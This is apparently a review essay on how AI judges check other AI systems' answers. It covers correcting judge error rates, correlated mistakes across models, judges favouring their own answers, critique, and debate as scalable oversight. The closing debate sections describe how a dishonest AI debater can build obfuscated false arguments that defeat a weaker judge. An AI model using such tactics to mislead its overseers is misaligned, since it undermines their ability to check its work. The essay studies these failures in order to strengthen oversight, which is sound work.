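With q = 0.80, a = 0.95 and r = 0.70, the result is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. Out of 1,000 answers, then, about 769 are right, and the judge accepts 731 of those and 69 of the 231 wrong ones. That makes 800 accepted answers, which matches q = 0.80.

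An uncorrected pass rate overstates the accuracy of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. The judge mistakenly passes some wrong answers and rejects some right ones, and wrongful passes become more common as the system gives more wrong answers. For this judge, the two kinds of error balance when the system is right about 86% of the time.

The denominator, a + r − 1, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. If it is zero, the judge accepts both equally often, so its pass rate can't be used to estimate accuracy. If it is small, the formula magnifies any error in the other figures. A one-point error in q shifts the result by about 1.5 points when the denominator is 0.65 and by ten points when it is 0.1.

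To measure a and r, someone has to run the judge on answers that people have already marked. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, narrowing the estimate of true accuracy to a range ten points wide takes about 200 marked answers. The same people could instead mark 200 of the system's own answers and calculate its accuracy directly. The paper's formulas imply that, even in the most favourable case, a judge must be right about 85% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers before the correction gives a more precise estimate than direct marking. None of the seven judges tested met the paper's condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot replies, though the strongest came close. On another set, AlpacaEval, even a small model met it.

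Both sources can also be used at once. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine many judge labels with a few human labels, which they use to rule out implausible values for the judge's error rates. The largest improvement came from estimating those rates separately for different levels of the judge's confidence, which reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, mainly when human labels were scarce.

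If people could measure a and r once and reuse them for every system they wanted to test, they would need fewer human labels. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if one system is right much more often than another, as long as the judge treats right answers the same way whichever system wrote them, and does the same for wrong answers.

That condition can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge was poor at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: its a + r − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Its raw pass rates put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded a tie. Using separate error rates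 for each model avoided this confident error, but the margin of error was then too wide to be useful.

Much stronger judges can have the same problem. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 mark 4,530 answers that six question-answering systems gave to questions about a type of solar cell. The researchers calculated the correct answers from a database of 45,441 experimental records. Without seeing these correct answers, the judge accepted 69.3% of the systems' right answers and rejected 88.9% of their wrong ones.

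One of the six systems could query the database itself. The judge accepted 66.4% of its answers, although only 52.6% were right. Putting 66.4% into the formula with the judge's overall error rates gives a "corrected" accuracy of about 95%, far worse than no correction. The overall rates don't fit this system. The judge accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 11.1% across all six systems, evidently because exact figures from a database query looked convincing.

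The marked examples therefore have to resemble the answers being tested and come from the same AI system. In medicine or law, this means paying experts to mark new examples whenever the system changes enough to make different mistakes.

Sometimes no single expert can check the whole answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, point out that a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. For a question with four options, they choose one option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, they check whether the AI system chose that option. The system never chooses the excluded option when it is right, and chooses it a third of the time when it is wrong. So if it chooses the excluded option 10% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time, and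 its accuracy is 70%.

Each partial judgment gives less information than a full one. If a system is 70% accurate, it takes nearly four times as many partial judgments to match the precision of ordinary marking. The method also needs a fixed list of options, and it estimates the system's accuracy but doesn't show whether any particular diagnosis is right.

### Tests with known errors

Another way to get marked examples is to damage correct answers. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, used a language model to make four increasingly inaccurate versions of each answer. One answer explains that Independence Day in the United States celebrates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776. The damaged versions all read smoothly, but the first moves the date to August 5, later ones change the year to 1781 and call the holiday unofficial, and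 the last describes the colonies as escaping Spanish rule.

A good judge should give each version a lower mark than the one before. Methods that split the answer into claims and compared each with a reference did this better than a single prompt asking for an overall mark. An overall mark can hide a wrong date in an otherwise accurate paragraph, which a claim-by-claim method would check separately. To see whether the planted errors were realistic, two evaluators compared them with errors written by a human expert. They had no preference in 85% of the pairs.

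The paper also reviews earlier tests, including one by Doddapaneni and colleagues (2024) in which AI judges missed the damage in more than half of cases on average. Judges with a reference answer did better. Those results come from older models, and even the new experiments date from 2025.

A judge can reject a flawed answer without having found the flaw. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested detecting and identifying flaws separately, using long solutions in which experts had marked the errors. Some of the errors were models' own mistakes and others were planted. The judges first had to say whether a solution was flawed, and then what was wrong with it. The researchers scored the first task with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when judges pass flawed solutions or reject correct ones.

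On medical questions, the best model scored 0.94 for detecting flawed solutions, while a single clinician scored 0.55. The model described the same error as the experts in 80% of the flawed solutions, compared with 34% for the clinician. Graduate-level science was harder, with a best detection score of 0.80, and the best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. On surgery questions, models did about as well as a majority vote of three clinicians.

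Performance was worst on arguments that were right about whether a computer program worked but wrong about why. The best model found the fault in the explanation in 40% of cases, and human programmers found it in 26%. Experts often described the same fault differently, so some of these apparent failures may only be disagreements about wording. Another AI model decided whether two descriptions matched, which adds some uncertainty.

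The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. A judge that detects flaws without explaining them properly can be enough for someone who only needs to discard bad answers. Someone who wants to repair an answer also needs the explanation to be correct, because a mistaken one may lead them to change a part that was right and leave the real error in place.

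### Judging a question without knowing the answer

A judge that can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed one. Many other questions are hard to check without answering them, so it matters a good deal whether the judge can answer them itself. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges tend to be better at recognising right answers than wrong ones. Judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers when they first wrote their own answer, provided that answer was right. When a judge was confident in a wrong answer, it penalised right answers for differing from its own. The paper recommends the method mainly for judges that are already accurate in the subject, which limits its value on the questions where people most need help.

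In their solar-cell study, Han and colleagues measured how much difference a reference answer makes. They tested each judge with the answer key, with the material the question-answering system had retrieved, and with just the question and answer. Only 20.4% of the answers were right. The last column of the table combines that figure with the judges' error rates.

| Judge | Extra material | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right |
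|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 11.1% | 30.7% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 45.7% | 41.1% | 25% |

With the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 made hardly any mistakes. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, still accepted a tenth of the wrong answers, so even comparing an answer with a key takes some ability. Without the key, Qwen3-14B was close to useless and ranked the least accurate of the six systems first.

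The retrieved passages helped Claude Opus 5.5 very little. Many questions asked for something like a median or a trend across hundreds of papers, but the judge saw at most eight passages. Without the key, it did no better than chance on comparisons and trends. It also had trouble with questions about a single paper, accepting 35% of the wrong answers without the passages and 30% with them. A paper may report results for several cells, and an efficiency of 16.5% looks equally plausible whether it belongs to the best cell or to one made for comparison.

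With the retrieved material, the judge rejected a third of the right answers but accepted enough wrong ones to offset them. Its overall pass rate was 20.8%, close to the true accuracy of 20.4%, so the totals alone would have made it look excellent.

Seeing how a system reached its answer was more useful. When the judge had access to the queries and results from the system that queried the database, its rate of false passes on that system's answers fell from 46.6% to 26.0%. For example, it flagged a query that calculated a mean when the question asked for a median, an error it could detect without having the correct number. It still missed about a quarter of the errors, compared with fewer than 1% when it had the answer key.

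*FindTheFlaws* contains a similar comparison for long scientific solutions. When Recchia and colleagues gave the model o3 a correct solution alongside the flawed one, its account of the first error matched the experts' in 79% of cases. The best result without a correct solution was 69%. The smaller gap makes sense, since a judge can spot some contradictions and bad steps in a written argument from the text alone.

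A reference answer exists only if somebody has already answered the question. Researchers can use one to mark a test, but a person with a new legal or medical problem has to rely on a judge without one. Without any extra material, Claude Opus 5.5 was about six times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, and its approval raised the chance that an answer was right from 20% to 62%. Its approval was strong evidence compared with that of the human checkers described earlier, but more than a third of the answers it approved were wrong. A judge that tends to make the same mistakes as the model it is judging could do worse.

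### Who answers for relying on the check

Even when a check is correct, somebody has to decide whether to prescribe the drug or file the document. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems that verify AI outputs address correctness but do not settle who is accountable. In their view, even if the verification were perfect, high-stakes work would need the endorsement of a person who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use.

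One objection is that AI systems produce material much faster than anyone can read it, so a rule of this kind would cancel most of the benefit of using them. Liu and colleagues reply that not everything needs the same scrutiny, and that people waste effort by checking the same things separately. They propose recording each validated claim with its evidence, the conditions under which it holds and the name of the person who checked it. In their example, a senior engineer confirms that a certain way of sharing database connections causes trouble in busy web services. Later users can see the confirmation, and one adds an exception after finding a case where the advice doesn't apply. Unchecked claims carry a label saying so.

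The paper proposes the system but doesn't test it. Reusing a person's endorsement has the same weakness as reusing a judge's error rates, because somebody has to notice when a new case differs from the old ones. The proposal also does little for a non-expert working alone, who can accept responsibility for an answer but lacks the understanding that is supposed to go with it.

Routing by confidence divides responsibility differently. In the arrangement Jain and colleagues tested, no person would read the 1,638 sentences on which the AI judge was confident, so nobody could vouch for any one of them. Whoever chose the confidence cut-off could still be held responsible for that choice and for measuring how many errors it would let through.

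## Why two AI systems make the same mistakes

A second AI judge could catch some of the errors that the first one misses. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the first judge misses 20% of the wrong ones. Then 20 wrong answers get through, or 2% of the total. If the second judge also misses 20%, and its misses are independent of the first judge's, only about 4 of those 20 would get through, or 0.4% of the total.

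This assumes that the errors the first judge missed are no harder than average for the second. If the second judge misses 60% of those 20 errors, 12 wrong answers get through, or 1.2% of the total. The second judge may still miss only 20 of the 100 errors when tested on its own, but 12 of those are errors the first judge also missed. The two judges then have correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance.

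Two judges can miss the same errors more often than chance would predict even if they have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the 100 wrong answers are so obvious that every judge catches them, and each judge independently misses 40% of the rest. Each judge then misses 20 errors. The 20 that the first judge misses are all hard, so the second misses 40% of them, or 8. If all 100 errors were equally hard to spot, the second would miss only 20% of those 20, or 4.

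Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write a program for the same job, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces the method to 1978. The method relies on separately written programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 versions of one program. Ganssle, who edits a publication on embedded software, says each version went through a million tests.

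The versions were extremely reliable individually. But *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program in their experiment, and supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. The 1990 analysis also concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent shared failures. Whether versions fail independently has become a practical question again because AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program.

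### How many judges a panel is worth

A standard formula converts a panel of correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. If there are n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the effective number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from the statistics of averages. Averaging n independent measurements divides their variance (a measure of random scatter) by n, while averaging correlated measurements divides it only by the smaller number the formula gives.

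Nine judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6 independent judges. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here. In the opening example, where the second judge missed 60% of what the first missed, the correlation is 0.5 and the two judges are worth about 1.3 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families (groups of related models from one maker). The models acted as judges, deciding whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single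 judge. If judges with the same individual error rates had voted independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. That is an error rate of 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. People also disagreed about some of the pairs, but even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

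A panel can still improve accuracy when its effective number is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shopping, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt for the same family.

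The formula can also make a panel look better than it is, because an average correlation can hide blind spots that all the judges share. Suppose each of nine judges misses 20% of wrong answers. Of every 100 wrong answers, all nine judges miss the same 10, and each judge independently has a one-in-nine chance of missing each of the other 90. The correlation between any two judges is then about 0.44, so under the formula the panel is equivalent to about two independent judges. Two independent judges would both miss only 4 of the 100 wrong answers, but all nine of these judges miss 10, and adding a hundred more judges with the same blind spot would not reduce that number.

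### Choosing the same wrong answer

Two models can both get a question wrong without making the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. It uses only those questions because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right.

The researchers used results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Some agreement above chance is expected, because one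 wrong option is often more tempting than the others, but some of the overlap is hard to explain that way. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusually high or low human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

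Models from the same maker agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. Sharing a maker had no clear effect on the résumés. Sharing a base architecture, the model's underlying design, raised agreement by 7.6 points on the larger leaderboard, the only one with that information. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after accounting for the maker. The estimates imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on their shared errors more often than two average models, by about 13 points on the smaller leaderboard and about 5 on the larger one.

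Someone who picks the best model from each of two companies may get a pair with unusually similar mistakes. One reason may be that accurate models fail mostly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would also make good models' mistakes look similar, because the models would all give the right answer and all be marked wrong.

Shared mistakes also distort the scores an AI judge gives. Kim and colleagues tested simple judges that answer each question themselves and accept any answer that matches their own. These judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related models, and underrated stronger ones.

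In an example with invented numbers, a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and accepts another model's answers only when they match its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 55 of the judge's 80. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers. It then accepts 64 answers in total, though only 60 of the model's answers are right. If they had given the same wrong answer on only a third of the 15, the judge would have accepted exactly 60. A stronger model gets 90 right, including 77 of the judge's 80. The judge rejects the other 13 correct answers because they contradict its own wrong ones. Even with about 4 matching mistakes, it accepts only 81 answers.

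The researchers also simulated employers using AI to screen job applicants. If 20 employers each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model to pick its quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been poor candidates, but applying to more employers gave them few independent chances.

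Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure. They measured how closely two models agreed in the probabilities they gave to each possible answer, beyond the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

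They also had nine judges mark written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

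### Two kinds of judge, the same errors

The models in those two studies are now old. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested recent ones in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* and asked whether a judge built differently would make different mistakes. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each, without writing anything. A language model usually reasons in words before giving its verdict. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on 5,003 judgments that people had also made, such as ratings of essays and chatbot replies.

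In 84 cases where Jev was confident and disagreed with the human label, the language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

Shared mistakes limit how much a second AI judge can add. In the fact-checking study described earlier, Jain and colleagues improved accuracy by sending their AI judge's doubtful verdicts to people, whose mistakes partly differed from the AI's. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending Jev's doubtful verdicts to a language model instead. With the cut-off for doubtful verdicts chosen on separate data, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points and did worse on six of the nine test sets. It did save money, because decision models are much cheaper to run than language models.

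When the judges both disagreed with the human labels, they may not always have been mistaken. The people who rated the essays and replies may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, and they often disagreed among themselves on the cases where Jev was confidently wrong. But the judges also made some of the same errors on cases where the human raters were unanimous.

Nobody has fully explained why the errors overlap. Language models learn from much of the same public text, so a popular misconception can reach all of them. A maker may also use one model's output to train another. The Decider has links to two other makers because it is a modified Qwen model and its published training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of the examples. Rao and Callison-Burch list other possible causes, including that models read the instructions literally and are reluctant to give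 top marks, but could not separate them. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to make models make different mistakes.

### A judge's favour for its own answers

An AI judge that checks the work of its own model is not a very independent check, and it may also favour that work, which researchers call self-preference. Self-preference is hard to measure because the answer the judge favours may really be the best one.

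Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges which model had written each answer made the gap slightly smaller, so they were not simply favouring answers labelled with their own names.

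If a model gives weight to a certain treatment, it will probably mention that treatment in its answer and then score answers higher when they mention it. That alone could produce self-preference, even if the model doesn't recognise its own work. The study doesn't show which ranking was better, because the researchers had not finished their comparison with doctors' judgments.

Using another model from the same family doesn't remove the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested small and medium-sized models from four families as judges of paired answers, and no model judged its own. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others made Qwen look strongly biased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

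Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, and the average word fragment in a same-family answer was about twice as probable as in an answer from another family. Once they accounted for predictability, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61% but didn't disappear. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

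On questions with known answers, researchers can tell whether a model is right to prefer its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, looked at cases where exactly one of two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still preferred its own in 86% of cases. More accurate models tended to prefer their own answers more often in cases where those answers were wrong.

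Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned whether judges' preference for their own answers is favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judges often preferred that too. On average, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, though some judges still clearly favoured themselves.

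How to fix a wrong verdict depends on its cause. If the judge favours its own answers, a judge from another maker should help. If the judge can't answer the question itself, the user needs one that can, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a model from another maker will often fail on the same questions.

### Disagreement as a warning

When two models share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, but it is still evidence. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, and both are wrong on 12. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those 12, they agree on about 79 questions, of which 72 are right. An answer they agree on then has about a 91% chance of being right, compared with 80% for an answer from one model alone. Flagging every disagreement would catch about 13 of the first model's 20 errors, but would also flag 8 of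 its correct answers.

Kohli's panel showed the same thing in practice. The majority verdict was right 90.9% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 63.1% of the time when they disagreed.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheaper signal that doesn't require the second model to write an answer. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a program records how probable the second model finds each piece of the answer. In their example, one model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the other gives "1942" a low probability. The score is:

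exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability of each piece of the answer, so a higher score means a more surprising answer. On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time on average. Using the first model's own uncertainty as the score gave 59%, and chance would give 50%.

The checker did not have to be much stronger than the model it checked. On MMLU, the size of the gap in ability made no clear difference, and pairs of same-size models from different families worked well. One of the best results came from Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B, which scored about 90% on the same measure. Although the two models are the same size, Qwen did better on the questions themselves, getting 72% right compared with OLMo's 56%.

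A stronger checker helped when models had to recall facts without a list of options. For Llama-1B's answers, the measure was 94% with Llama-3-8B as the checker and 74% with Qwen-7B, which knew fewer of the answers. Llama-3-8B is from the same family as Llama-1B, so the checker's knowledge mattered more in this case than having a different maker. All these models were small and made many mistakes. The signal may be weaker between leading models, whose errors overlap more.

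Using disagreement to find errors also has a limit that better models cannot remove. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, points out that contradictory verdicts reveal an error even without an answer key, but matching verdicts cannot prove that both judges are right. A person who checks an answer only when two chatbots disagree will therefore miss the mistakes they share.

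### Making a second check more independent

Giving the second judge different evidence is probably the easiest way to make its check more independent. Two judges that read only the question and the answer have to rely on their training, and both may have learned the same misconception. In the solar-cell study by Han and colleagues, a judge accepted far fewer of one system's wrong answers once it could see the system's database queries and their results. Two judges that search the web may still find the same mistaken page, so it is better for the second to use a different source.

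A different method helps if it fails for different reasons. Code tests and proof checkers don't depend on whether an argument sounds plausible. Asking a language model to adopt another role or reason for longer is a much smaller change. In Kohli's experiment, step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors slightly more alike, reducing the panel's worth from 2.2 judges to 1.9. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after adding their control.

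People can also check AI outputs. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the sentence tasks, about twice the figure for the nine models. But those were ordinary annotators judging everyday sentences, and the earlier experiments showed that non-experts can do very badly on law or medicine. A checker that makes different mistakes still has to be right often enough to be useful. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, employers got better matches by using the newest models than by picking models at random, even though the newest models' errors overlapped more.

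Different training data should help as well, but outsiders can rarely confirm that two models have it, because makers seldom publish their data. A different brand name is weak evidence that the data differs. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's worth fell to 1.9.

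An organisation can measure the overlap by collecting wrong answers that the first checker accepted and counting how many the second rejects. In the opening example, the second judge rejected 80% of these answers if its errors were independent and only 40% if they overlapped. But if the first checker accepts 20 wrong answers per 1,000 answers checked, finding 50 of them means determining whether about 2,500 answers are correct.

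## Critique, debate and cross-examination between AI systems

When an AI judge rejects an answer, a non-expert has two conflicting opinions and usually can't tell which is right. A second AI system may be more useful if it shows where the answer goes wrong and leaves the decision to the person. Finding a wrong price in a long calculation takes patience, but almost anyone can look up the price once someone has pointed to it. Work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, tries to exploit this difference between finding an error and checking it.

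### Critique

In critique, one model gives an answer and another lists its flaws. A person then checks each objection, drops the false ones, and decides whether the rest are serious enough to reject the answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested critiques of summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested critiques of code written by AI. The critics also reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics, but that their own answers were harder to criticise.

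A critic's objections should each be checked because some of them are false. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, and a critic objects to 30% of its right answers and raises valid objections to 80% of its wrong ones. If a person rejects every answer the critic objects to, they accept 210 right answers and 20 wrong ones out of 400. If they instead check each objection, and judge it correctly 90% of the time, they accept 291 right answers and 28 wrong ones. About 91% of the accepted answers are right in either case, but checking the objections keeps 81 more right answers.

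### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems, often copies of one model, argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Formats vary between studies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Both wrote at the same time and saw only the turns from earlier rounds, so neither had the advantage of speaking second.

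The aquarium task described earlier shows how a debate might go, here with invented prices. A family of two adults and two children plans four visits, and annual passes for all four people cost $400. One debater says the passes save $160, and the other says $120. In their opening turns, they agree on everything except the price of a child's ticket, which the first gives as $30 and the second as $25. In the next round, the second debater quotes the aquarium's price list, and the first replies that $25 is the weekday price and the family is going at weekends. In the last round, the second points to a line in the list that says prices are the same every day. The judge opens the list, reads that line and accepts $120, without redoing the sums or searching for prices.

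*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same narrowing in software. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a library the company runs, and the judge can check that without understanding the program.

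The judge in the aquarium debate could settle the dispute because the price list was available. Without it, the judge would have had to decide which debater sounded more believable. And if both debaters had made the same mistake about the adult ticket, as two similar models easily might, neither would have pointed it out.

### How a weak judge could settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They assumed two debaters with unlimited computing power who both play as well as possible, and a judge whose work can grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with the same limit on its memory, however long it takes. Most researchers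 believe that PSPACE contains many problems the judge could not solve alone.

The reason is that debaters can repeatedly split a long calculation in half. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory can run for about 2 to the power of 1,000 steps before it repeats itself, far more than anyone could check. Suppose one debater makes a false claim about the final result. The rules require this debater to state what the memory contains halfway through. At least one half must then contain an error, because either the computer never reaches that state at the halfway point or that state doesn't lead to the claimed result. The opponent says which half is wrong, and the first debater must then state what the memory contains in the middle of that half. After about 1,000 rounds, only one step remains, which the judge can check. A calculation of a million steps needs only 20 rounds.

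Barnes and Christiano later added a form of cross-examination to debate, which extends the result to a still larger class called NEXP. But both results require an honest debater who knows the true state of the memory halfway through an astronomically long calculation, which no real system could work out.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed this assumption. In its version of debate, the honest debater needs to do only slightly more work than solving the problem would take, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments also stays fixed as the problem grows. If an AI system drafted a contract, for example, a person would rule on a small number of sentences, and on the same number for a contract ten times as long. The result still holds if human judgments vary randomly.

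However, the method requires the debater to write out all of its reasoning in a form that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. For a program, that would mean documentation thorough enough to answer any reasonable objection to any part of it. The method also covers fewer problems than the original result, because it leaves out those that only a debater with unlimited computing power could solve.

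### When nobody can find the flaw

Splitting an argument into parts has another weakness, which Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a false case whose flaw is too hard for anyone to find, even when both debaters know it has one.

Suppose the question is whether a number hundreds of digits long is prime. A fast test can show that it is not, without revealing any of its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false. But choosing the right range means finding a factor, and RSA encryption relies on this being hard. If the honest debater picks the wrong range, the debate continues with a claim that is true, and the dishonest debater wins. A judge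 could run the fast test in this case, but many arguments have no such shortcut. Barnes also saw arguments like the dishonest debater's arise in debate experiments without anyone intending them.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument instead of splitting it. Prover-estimator debate, the newer method, keeps the splitting but changes the opponent's task. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then chooses one of these to continue with and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward, which is larger the further off the estimate was.

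A prover gains little from a flaw it can't locate. Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover chooses will probably be true, so the estimate is off by only a tenth. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to at most a hundredth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator in this game can, on average, match a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The majority would be overturned only if a quarter of those favourable studies were wrong, so a 1% chance of error in each study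 adds at most 4% to the chance that the conclusion is wrong. In a proof of 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to 100%. The estimator can defeat such a proof, even a correct one, by expressing a little doubt about every step.

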